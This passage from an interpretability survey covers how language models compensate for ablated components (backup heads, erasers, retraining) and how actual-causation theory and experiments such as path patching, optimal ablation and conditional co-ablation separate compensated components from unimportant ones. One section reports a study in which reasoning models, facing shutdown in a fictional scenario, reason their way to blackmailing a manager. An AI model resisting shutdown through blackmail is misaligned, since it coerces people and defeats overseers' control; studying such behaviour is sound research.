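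It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Among 447 answers in which the model had corrected itself, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance. Steered text with no earlier text to build on scored 8.7. When the researchers supplied an on-topic passage of matching length, the steered continuation scored 30.4, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the gap between 8.7 and 54.5. For the rest, the specific wording of the correction may provide better context than a generic passage, or some process inside the model may also counteract the vector. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

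Feedback through text also complicates experiments on written reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a researcher can delete a step to see whether the answer changes. But the model may write the step again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a fictional scenario where an AI system learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. At each sentence, they had the model write a new continuation 100 times.

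They also measured how persistently a sentence's content returned after they removed it. They regenerated the text from that sentence onwards and looked for the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match was close enough, they regenerated the text from the matching sentence, and they repeated this until no close match appeared. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this took. Statements about the model's own survival had the lowest resilience, at about one to four rounds. Statements of a plan were more resilient.

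Deleting a sentence once is a push, while keeping its content out of all the later text is closer to a clamp. After a single deletion, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When Macar and colleagues instead compared the original outcomes with those from continuations in which the content never returned, plans mattered more and statements about survival had almost no effect.

The second comparison isn't a true clamp, though, because it selects continuations in which the content stays absent, and the model's decision can influence whether it does. A continuation that turns towards a polite appeal early on is unlikely to mention a blackmail plan later, so the plan's absence may be partly a result of the decision rather than its cause. A true clamp would block the content without selecting for anything else, which is difficult to do with text.

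Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. The handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. Macar and colleagues attribute this partly to error correction, since the model can return to its earlier course after a sentence it would not have written.

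A recovered answer can also have more than one explanation. To distinguish them, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes questions that the model first answered correctly, alters one reasoning step, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The model may then carry the error through to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without mentioning the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and checks the later reasoning as well as the final answer.

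*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* treats any recovery as evidence that the written reasoning did not determine the answer. That is plausible when the model recovers without mentioning the error. But when it corrects the error in writing, the answer may depend on that correction, which is also part of the written reasoning. An unchanged answer is therefore as ambiguous as unchanged logits after an ablation.

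### Retraining after a removal

Training is also a feedback process, because the weights determine the errors and the errors determine how the weights change next. It stops when no small change to the weights would reduce the errors. Many sets of weights can satisfy this condition, so the final weights depend on the initial ones.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, damaged small models that identify names of people, places and organisations in text. In DistilBERT, they set to zero the weights of the half of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

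Retraining restored nearly all of the model's performance but not its original internal arrangement, much as the bathtub's outflow recovers while its water level changes. The concept had moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had responded to similar concepts before the damage. But recovery doesn't require the removed neurons to have carried a particular concept. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing the same number of neurons at random did more harm than removing the place-name neurons, and retraining repaired that damage too.

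Sometimes a component that lost its role regains it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) retrains a corrupted model for three passes on its original data, for a task in which the model has to complete a date with a later year. An attention head that had lost its role, L9H1, regained its attention pattern and its place in the circuit. The corruption was a temporary perturbation, since retraining could change the head again. If the researchers had held the head's output at zero throughout retraining, the function could have returned only through other components.

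Functions can also move between components even when nothing is removed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows the induction heads of three models through training. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared early and persisted, but the heads responsible for it changed. The first and final groups of heads shared only about a third of their combined members. So if a function appears in new heads after a removal and retraining, the removal may not be the cause. A researcher could check this by training an undamaged copy of the model for the same length of time and measuring how much the function moves.

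## Is a component a cause if removing it changes little?

Later layers, further text and retraining can restore an output after a researcher removes a component. If the output would have been nearly the same without the component, it is unclear whether the component caused the output.

The simplest test is the but-for test, standard in law, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Ablating a component applies this test, but the test gives the wrong answer when a backup takes over. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee. The victim drinks it and dies, but if the assassin had not acted, a second one would have poisoned the coffee instead. The first assassin's act killed the victim, yet it fails the but-for test because the victim would have died either way.

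The name movers in GPT-2 small are in nearly the same position, since the model still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one when they are removed. According to the but-for test, they did not cause the right name to be more probable.

The test concerns actual causation, or why a particular event happened, such as one output on one prompt. General claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer" or "this head copies names", need different evidence.

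### Two active causes, or one active and one waiting

The but-for test also fails if both assassins poison the coffee at the same moment, each with a lethal dose. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because both causes act and either alone would have been enough. They call the case with the backup preemption, because one cause acts and keeps the other from acting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) reports that nearly everyone regards the cause that acted in a case of preemption as a real cause, and names only Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens as dissenters. Judgements about overdetermination are less clear. According to Hitchcock, most people count both poisonings as causes, but the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 work began the modern debate, said he had no clear intuition.

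*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this distinction to neural networks and classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Overdetermination would require two active components that together have hardly more effect than either one alone. This could happen if a later component saturates. Suppose its activation is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), x is −3 without any input, and two neurons each add 6 to x. The activation is then 0.9999 with both neurons, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Each neuron looks unimportant when removed alone, although the two together account for nearly all of the activation.

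As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of this kind in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

Backup and overdetermination call for different experiments. A backup responds to the loss of the main component, so a researcher can expose the main component's role by preventing that response. In overdetermination, no component responds to the loss of another, so a researcher has to remove both causes to see what they do.

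The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit neither category exactly, because they were partly active and partly in reserve. As a group, they already supported the right name in the intact model, and they supported it more strongly without the name movers.

### Holding the backup still

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The definition applies to a structural causal model without loops whose outside variables have given values. In such a model, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

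1. X really has the value x, and the outcome really occurs.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome disappears if one changes X to some other value while holding W at its actual values.
3. If X stands for several variables, no smaller selection of them meets the first two conditions.

A main component P with a backup B gives the simplest model of preemption:

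P = 1

B = 1 − P

Y = P or B

The output Y is 1 if either component, P or its backup B, is 1. Hitchcock uses the same equations for the assassin and the backup. In the intact network, P is 1, B is 0 and Y is 1. Setting P to 0 switches B to 1, so Y stays at 1. But if we hold B at its actual value of 0 and set P to 0, Y falls to 0. So P = 1 is an actual cause of Y = 1. B = 0 is not a cause, because Y would still be 1 if B were 1.

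Changing P while holding B at its original value also measures P's direct effect. Removing P has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −1. In general, the test corresponds to the total effect when W is empty, which is the but-for test, and to the direct effect when W contains all the other components.

The definition also allows sets in between. Suppose that a head F only decides which of two later heads copies a name:

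R = F

L = 1 − F

Y = R or L

When F is 1, R does the copying. If we remove F, L copies instead, so Y stays at 1 and the total effect is 0. The direct effect is also 0, because F doesn't write directly to the output. But if we hold only L at 0, removing F turns off R, and Y falls to 0. F is therefore an actual cause, even though both of the usual measures of its effect are 0.

Philosophers call such a case a switch, and many would deny that the component is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a switch that sends power to one of two bulbs in a room. Flipping the switch affects how the room gets its light, but it seems wrong to say that flipping it causes the room to be lit. Halpern shows that the answer also depends on the choice of variables. If a train can take either of two tracks that later rejoin, sending it down the right-hand track is not a cause of its arrival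 in a model with one variable for the track, but it is a cause in a model with a separate variable for each track. A model with one variable per component resembles the second model.

Halpern simplified the definition by restricting W to its actual values. The earlier versions also allowed hypothetical values, which made too many things causes. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison the coffee and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival under the earlier versions, because it would have mattered if there had been poison, but not under the modified definition. By the same reasoning, a copy-suppressing head should not count as a cause on a prompt where no earlier component predicted a repeated word.

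The stricter rule has a drawback when an outcome is overdetermined. If Y = P or Q and both P and Q are 1, holding other variables at their actual values cannot make Y depend on P alone. Under Halpern's definition, P and Q are therefore a cause together, and each is "part of a cause".

A pollution example shows how such verdicts depend on the threshold when contributions add up, as they do in a logit. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only A is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two are a cause together. Similarly, whether a head caused a model to rank the right name first depends on how far ahead the name was. If the outcome is instead the exact gap between the names, any head whose removal changes the gap at all is a cause, and the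 definition doesn't measure how much each cause matters.

Testing it can also be hard because there may be a huge number of sets W to try. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

### When the output would have been the same anyway

Erasure is a harder test for the definition. Let P write +1 to the output, and let a later component N write the opposite:

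P = 1

N = −P

Y = P + N

The output is 0. If P were removed, N would become 0 and the output would stay at 0. But removing P while holding N at −1 changes the output to −1. The definition therefore counts P as a cause of the output being 0, even though the output would have been 0 without P.

| Case | Intact output | Total effect of removal | Direct effect of removal | Halpern's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
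| P with a backup | 1 | 0 | −1 | Cause |
| P with an eraser | 0 | 0 | −1 | Cause |
| P and Q both active | 1 | 0 | 0 | Part of a cause |
| F as a switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cause |

Philosophers discuss the same structure in another story about coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote, then an accomplice adds poison to make the bodyguard look good, and the victim survives. The accomplice would not have added the poison without the antidote. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Hitchcock reports that many people reject this conclusion, some accept it and many have no clear view. Halpern finds it unreasonable, although all three versions of the definition imply it.

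Halpern's remedy is to consider how normal each imagined situation is. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already added a theory of defaults to an earlier version of the definition. To show that the antidote is a cause, we must imagine the accomplice adding poison without the antidote, which contradicts the story. Halpern argues that such an abnormal situation should not count.

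That reason alone would prove too much, because a backup that stays silent after the main component has gone also breaks its own rule, yet nearly everyone wants to call the main component a cause. Hitchcock separates the two cases by giving each variable a default value, which it has when nothing intervenes. A set of connected variables is self-contained if each variable takes its default value whenever its causes within the set do. Hitchcock argues that the but-for test matches our judgements in self-contained sets. In other sets, one may need a test like Halpern's.

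Suppose the default for every component is 0. In the case with the eraser N, N is 0 whenever P is 0, so the set is self-contained and the but-for test applies. By that test, P is not a cause of the output. In the case with the backup B, B becomes active when P is 0, so the set is not self-contained. P can therefore still be a cause, and holding B fixed shows that it is one. Hitchcock's distinction gives the answer most people want in both cases.

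However, it is hard to say what an attention head's default is. Hitchcock takes defaults from science or everyday knowledge, such as the expectation that a living person will stay alive. No comparable theory implies that a head should write zero. In the name task, the name movers are active on almost every prompt, so one could equally treat activity as their default. If P's default is 1, B's is 0 and Y's is 1, the backup model becomes self-contained, and P is not a cause under Hitchcock's rule. The choice of default can thus reverse the verdict, much as the choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation.

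Philosophers have not settled how to use defaults either. Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) criticised standard accounts for leaving out defaults and proposed a new theory. Hitchcock's reply of the same title (2009) gave counterexamples to that theory.

For erasure, describing the outcome more carefully removes part of the puzzle. Suppose P can only be 0 or 1, and the outcome is "the token gets no boost", meaning Y is not above 0. If we hold N at −1 and remove P, Y is −1, which is still not a boost, so P is not a cause of this outcome. P helps explain how the output came to be exactly 0, as the sum of +1 and −1, but not why the token got no boost.

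### The original layer or its replacement

McGrath and colleagues asked which component is responsible for a network's output when another can compensate for it. It could be the layer that has the effect in the intact network, or the parts that take over when that layer is ablated. They suggested that the theory of actual causation might help, but did not apply it.

In the simple backup model, the definition gives a clear answer because its first condition requires a cause to have happened. In the intact run, P is active and is the cause of the output. In the ablated run, B is active and is the cause of the same output, since removing B as well would bring it to 0. The answer is less clear for real layers because a replacement may already contribute something in the intact network.

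Mueller is more concerned with causes that researchers never find, and writes that single ablations would find the preempting component but miss its backup. But if the backup fully compensates when the preempting component is ablated, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, and single ablations miss both.

Accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable may bias the results because, as Mueller argues, the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will tend to hide those kinds. These puzzles are still relevant to networks even though they concern causes that either operate or don't, while effects in networks vary in size. Researchers often reduce those sizes to a yes or no by keeping only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and redundant components are likely to fall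 below it.

Single ablations can also miss components that matter only to an intermediate step. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. So an outcome can depend on a step without depending on what caused that step. The same is true of erasure, where the eraser's activity depends on P and the output depends on the eraser, but the output doesn't depend on P.

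To show what this can hide, Mueller returned to a published circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. The circuit included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but did not show how earlier layers produced it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation, instead of the final logits, as the outcome. This revealed a chain from features that detect particular numbers to features for sequences of numbers to features for increasing sequences. These components matter for explaining how the model recognises a sequence, even if their effect on the final answer is too small to pass a threshold. Mueller warns that keeping every such local cause would make circuits too large to understand.

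*Skill Path* (2024), which looks for language skills in circuits, adopts Mueller's points about preemption and about dependence across several steps. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies Halpern's modified definition to the predictions of neural networks, but it adds causal structure among the inputs, not the layers. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the same definition and tests its method on artificial cases of preemption and overdetermination. It also describes a newer approach by Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Under that approach, two overdetermining components can each be a full cause, because each suffices alone.

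### What "important" could mean

One answer is that a component's importance is its total effect. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) takes this view and calls a neuron causally important for a task if ablating it significantly harms performance. The best argument for this view is that someone who wants to prune a model needs to know what will happen without a component, which the total effect measures. The total effect includes what a component does through other components, which is most of what the S-inhibition heads do. Measuring it also lets every later component respond normally, whereas measuring a direct effect creates a combination of values that the network would not produce by itself. For example, a neuron might keep erasing a signal that is no longer there.

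A component's total effect depends on whether other components can compensate for its removal. If two components back each other up perfectly, each has a total effect of zero, but removing both for that reason would break the model. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, a ranking by total effect would be least reliable for the most important components.

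The argument for the direct effect is that the components' direct contributions add up to the logit the network actually produced. A name mover that supplied the name gets credit for it, even if another head would have supplied it otherwise. This agrees with the common judgement about preemption. However, the direct effect gives no credit to the earlier components that determined which name the name mover copied, and it gives full credit for a signal that a later layer mostly erases. McGrath and colleagues conclude that one can't interpret a layer's direct effect without considering the MLPs that respond to it.

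The remaining answer is that the total and direct effects measure different things. The total effect is what would change without the component, and the direct effect is what the component itself added to this output. Hitchcock's work offers a good argument for this view. A model's equations already predict the result of every intervention, and we judge which event was the cause only afterwards, when we assign responsibility. Researchers know all of a transformer's equations, so they can agree on everything the network would do and still disagree about which component was important.

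This is the most convincing of the three answers, but the total and direct effects are not always enough to identify what a component does. A head with a partial backup can have the same total and direct effects as a head whose signal a later neuron partly erases. Telling them apart also requires knowing what the later component was doing before the ablation. For the switch, both effects are zero, and only holding one of the two later heads fixed reveals what the switch does.

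Even after separating the questions, researchers who automate the search for circuits must choose a measure for ranking components. McGrath and colleagues, who discovered the Hydra effect while planning such a search, warn that ranking by total effect doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer. That ranking is still the right one for predicting the damage from removing one component. An explanation of a particular answer should start from the direct effects and then trace which earlier components produced them.

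## How can an experiment tell a compensated component from an unimportant one?

If ablating a component lowers the correct logit only slightly, either the component contributed little or later components made up for most of the loss. A second experiment can usually show which, but the right experiment depends on how the compensation works.

Three small example models each have a main component P and a later component L. In all three, the intact output is 1, and removing P lowers it by 0.3.

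- Small contribution: P adds 0.3, other parts add 0.7, and L adds nothing.
- Backup: P adds 1, and L adds 0.7 only if P is missing.
- Eraser: P adds 1, other parts add 0.7, and L subtracts 0.7 in response to P.

The table shows how far the output falls in four experiments. A negative number means that it rises.

| Experiment | Small contribution | Backup | Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove P | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
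| Remove P and hold L at its intact output | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove L | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Remove P and L | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

No single row distinguishes all three models. Removing P while holding L fixed shows that P contributes more than its removal alone suggests, but the result is the same whether L is a backup or an eraser. Removing just L distinguishes the two, because only an eraser lowers the output before anything is removed. In a real network, researchers would have to find L before running either test.

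### Comparing direct and total effects

The check that needs the least compute is to measure each component's direct and total effects. One ordinary run gives the direct effect of every component, and each total effect takes one more run. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 145 runs per prompt. A direct effect much larger than the total effect suggests that something later in the model compensated for the intervention.

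The comparison doesn't identify what responded, and it is of little use for components such as the S-inhibition heads, which act mainly through other heads. Ahmad and colleagues write that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable for components further from the output. They think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors instead and found most of the correction in the first two thirds of the network.

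### Holding later parts fixed

A researcher can find out which parts responded to an ablation by recording the intact run and then holding some later parts at their recorded values during the ablation. Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation by ablating a head with all later components frozen, once with the normalisation free to change and once with it frozen too. The difference between the two results is the part of the repair that comes from normalisation alone.

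Gong and colleagues froze every normalisation step in GPT-2 small while removing the name movers. The documented backup heads kept about 81% of the growth in their ablation effects, while average growth among the other heads fell from about zero to clearly negative. Normalisation had therefore been reducing the difference between the backup heads and the others, not creating it.

Freezing a later head after the ablation measures how much repair that head carries:

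repair by u = gap with S removed − gap with S removed and u frozen

Here S is the set of removed components, and the gap is the difference between the two names' logits. Testing each candidate takes one extra run. Freezing the eight documented backups together gives the 0.57 reported earlier.

A large fall doesn't prove that the frozen heads are backups, though. Gong and colleagues also froze the eight heads that a gradient-based method ranked highest, and the gap fell by 1.36 even though none was a documented backup. Freezing another set, chosen by how much each head's direct contribution changed, lowered the gap by 1.62. That set repeatedly included the copy-suppressing head L10H7. When frozen, a copy-suppressing head keeps opposing the answer as if the name movers were still active. Freezing therefore shows that a head's change helped, but not whether the head began to support the answer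 or stopped opposing it.

### Changing one route only

Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other route unchanged. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can replace the sender's normal output c with c′ for the chosen receiver alone, by giving it r − c + c′ in place of the stream r. All other components still receive c from the sender, so they respond only to changes in the receiver's output.

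In the backup model above, cutting only the route from P to the output lowers the output from 1 to 0, because L still reads P and adds nothing. Cutting only the route from P to L raises the output to 1.7, because L adds 0.7 while P still adds 1. The two changes, −1 and +0.7, sum to the −0.3 from removing P. Path patching can show that the repair runs through L. But the eraser gives the same three numbers, so distinguishing the two models still requires checking what L does in the intact model.

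The main difficulty with path patching is the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, without counting MLPs or routes that pass through several components. Path patching also puts the network in a state that ablation would not produce, because L acts as if P were gone while the output still includes P. Rushing and Nanda nevertheless recommend it over changing a component everywhere, as one way to keep the network closer to normal operation.

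### Using several strengths

Weakening a signal in steps, as in the dose experiments described earlier, can show whether a later component responds gradually or only after a large loss. Gong and colleagues did a simpler version in GPT-2 small. They scaled down the name movers' outputs a quarter at a time and measured how much ablating a backup head lowered the gap at each step. The average drop per backup head rose in nearly equal steps: 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. For random heads, it stayed slightly below zero.

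There is no sign of a threshold here, although averaging over heads and prompts could hide one. Testing five strengths also takes about five times as many runs as testing one. Scaling an output towards zero, like zero ablation, doesn't necessarily scale down the signal of interest. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this problem by using matched prompts, but many tasks have no obvious ones.

### Choosing the replacement value

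All of these experiments replace the component's output with another value, and any choice of value can produce activations that no real input would. Rushing and Nanda warn that models were never trained to handle such states and may behave erratically in them. They first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose. After tracing part of the repair to normalisation, they thought many other cases might also be uninteresting side effects of an unnatural state. They advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the size of the residual stream most, and suggest freezing the normalisation.

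*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes the information the component carried about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert false information, an effect the paper calls spoofing. The network may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive contradictory signals of a kind it did not encounter in training.

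Their remedy is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

The loss here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. Li and Janson search for the constant that minimizes this loss, starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. A method that draws replacements at random has an expected loss equal to the average loss of the constants it draws, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that. Since a constant deletes everything the component conveyed about the prompt, any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing.

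For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, at least two thirds of the damage that the usual methods cause when ablating a typical component comes from the value that replaces its output.

Optimal ablation can also separate important parts from unimportant ones more sharply than random noise does. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson used optimal ablation to remove the subject from factual sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They then restored the original last-token outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time. The best group of layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7%. When they removed the subject by adding random noise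 instead, as in earlier work, the figures were 20.2% and 7.0%.

Optimal ablation, though, is designed to measure how well the model could do without a component, which is a drawback when the component is compensated. If a backup can do the same work, the optimal constant may be one that activates the backup, and the component will then look even less important. That result is useful for pruning the model, but not for finding which component supplied the answer. Optimal ablation also requires a small training run to fit each component's constant, while the other methods need only a value that is easy to look up.

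The reference set for mean ablation needs to be chosen carefully because its class balance affects how much of the signal remains. Ahmad and colleagues show that if a fraction q of the set belongs to the same class as the prompt, the average dose (the remaining signal as a fraction of the original) is 2q − 1. If 80% of the set is true statements, mean ablation leaves 60% of the signal on true statements, on average, and leaves a signal of the same strength but opposite sign on false ones.

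### Removing components together

Suppose that removing component A alone lowers the output by 0.1, removing B alone also lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 1.0. If their effects simply added up, the joint loss would be 0.2. The difference is their interaction:

interaction = joint loss − loss from A − loss from B = 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8

Removing B causes a loss of 0.1 when A is present and 0.9 when A is absent, so its effect grows by 0.8. Removing an unimportant component would cause a loss of about 0.1 in both cases.

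The name movers and their backups show this pattern. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the gap between the names by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 0.72.

A positive interaction can occur without one component backing up the other. In the opening table, the interaction is 0.7 for both the backup (1 − 0.3 − 0) and the eraser (0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7). The choice of output measure can also produce one. Suppose two components each add 3 to the gap between two logits, and no other component affects it. Measured in logits, the interaction is zero. If these are the only two options, the probability of the right answer is 0.998 with both components, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Measured in probabilities, the interaction is therefore about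 0.41, though neither component responds to the other.

Negative interactions are common when components work in sequence. If A passes information to B and the output depends on both, removing either one harms the output as much as removing both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 36 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Each pair combined an S-inhibition head with an earlier head that helps it detect the repeated name. All 36 were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

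Testing pairs may also not be enough. If any one of three components can supply the answer, removing one or two changes nothing, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Only removing all three reveals what they do. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and the number of possible sets of all sizes doubles with each additional head, so nobody can test every set.

### Removing from a working run or restoring to a broken one

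The experiments described so far start from a working run and damage it. Researchers can also start from a broken run, on a prompt that lacks the relevant information, and restore one component to its value from the working run. The two methods can find entirely different components. The table shows how much the output changes for a pair of components that can raise it from 0 to 1.

| How the output depends on the pair | Remove one from the working run | Restore one to the broken run |
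|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | 1 |
| It needs both | 1 | 0 |

If either of two components is enough to produce an output of 1, removing one leaves the output unchanged, so both look unimportant. In the broken run, where neither works, restoring either one brings the output back to 1. If the output needs both, restoring only one has no effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who credit Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda with an earlier account of such cases, prove a general relation:

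effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

Here the interaction is between the component and everything that bypasses it. It is −1 when either one is enough to produce the output and +1 when both are necessary. For the name mover L9H9 in GPT-2 small, whose restoration and removal effects were 2.58 and 0.29, the interaction is about −2.3. This head ranks first of all 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by removal.

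Four of the documented backups resemble name movers, and they rank 4th to 12th by restoration but 15th to 128th by removal. Restoration misses most of the heads that help detect the repeated name. Only one of these nine heads ranks in the top 26 by restoration, while all nine do by removal (the published circuit has 26 heads). The broken prompt contained three different names, so the restored heads could act only if other parts of the network also had information about a repeated name, and those parts had none.

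Both methods may agree only because the two prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how much the component and the rest of the network change between the prompts, and by how strongly the later computation curves between those states.

In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.509 when the second prompt had three unrelated names and 0.919 when it only swapped the two names. But the swapped prompt still repeats one of the names. With that prompt, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by removal, although one had ranked second with unrelated names. The methods can therefore agree because the experiment no longer tests part of the mechanism.

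Running both experiments takes roughly twice the work. A large gap between their results is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the compensating component. Although the four backups that resemble name movers all had negative interactions with the rest of the model, three of them hardly responded to the loss of the name movers.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find what compensates for a known set of components, Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher supplies the set S, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks every other head by how much more its ablation matters once S is missing. For each candidate head u:

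1. Ablate u in the intact model and record how all the logits change.
2. Ablate S, which gives a new baseline shared by all candidates.
3. Ablate u as well, and record how the logits change from that baseline.
4. Score u as the size of the change in step 3 minus the size of the change in step 1.

The size is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes described earlier, so computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the name task, scoring the 141 candidates takes 283 runs beyond the intact one. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and would miss interactions among three or more heads. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in u's effect between steps 1 and 3 exactly equals the sum of the interactions of every order between u and members of S. In Llama-3.1-8B, scoring all 1,024 heads on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

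In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 60.3% when heads were ranked by single ablations and 66.5% for the best of three gradient-based methods applied to the intact model. The first ranking was less accurate near the top, with four of the eight documented backups in the top eight places and about six in the top twenty.

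Comparing the two states seems to matter more than how the score is computed. Applying the same subtraction to a gradient-based method gave 93.8%. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution gave 97.1%, but this ranking requires knowing the answer and is close to how Wang and colleagues had identified the backups. Even without ablation, ranking heads by how strongly they attended to the right name gave 96%. So the task shows that the method works, but not that it is the only good way to find these heads.

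Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found complete the explanation. They kept only a circuit's heads active and measured how much its response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit reduced the difference from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a difference of 0.50.

A stricter test was less successful. It compared removing the name movers and the eight top-ranked heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The gap between the names differed by 0.99 logits on average between the two cases, only somewhat better than the 1.24 for random heads.

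To test the scores beyond the known backups, they used four kinds of heads as S, with three prompt formats each. They computed the scores on one set of prompts and measured repair by freezing each candidate on another set. The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens. The scores can therefore help choose which heads to test, but the freezing experiment is still needed.

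The eight other models mentioned earlier, from 160 million to 8 billion parameters, had no documented backups. Gong and colleagues removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences. Choosing the ten with CoAx did 6.7 times as much damage on average as choosing them at random, with each model family weighted equally. A gradient-based method that used no measurements of the damaged model did about as well, at 6.9 times. In three of the models, choosing heads by single ablation did more damage than choosing them with CoAx.

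This test is also less specific than the one in GPT-2 small. In that model, removing the heads chosen by the gradient-based method did far more damage than removing the documented backups, even though none of the chosen heads was a documented backup. Greater damage in the eight models shows that the chosen heads matter for the task after S is removed, but not that they had replaced S.

The method also compares the sizes of effects, so it can miss a head whose effect changes sign. L11H2, for example, switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it after the loss of the name movers, but its effect on the gap shrank, so its score would be negative if judged by this gap alone. The main experiments cover only attention heads, although other studies found that MLPs do much of the repair.

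The most important limit is that the researcher has to know S. Using only one or two of the three name movers worked as well as using all three, but adding four unrelated heads to S reduced the 94% to 74%. Single ablations are a poor way to choose S, because self-repair masks the effect of ablating the components that belong in it. Direct effects or restoration are better starting points, and both would have identified L9H9.

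### Automated circuit discovery

Researchers now often use an algorithm to search for a circuit. The algorithm treats the network as a graph whose edges connect each component to the later ones that use its output, and looks for a small set of edges that preserves the model's behaviour. Li and Janson describe two common methods. ACDC starts with all the edges and ablates them one at a time, leaving out each edge whose removal increases the loss by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much removing each edge alone would increase the loss, and keeps the edges with the highest estimates.

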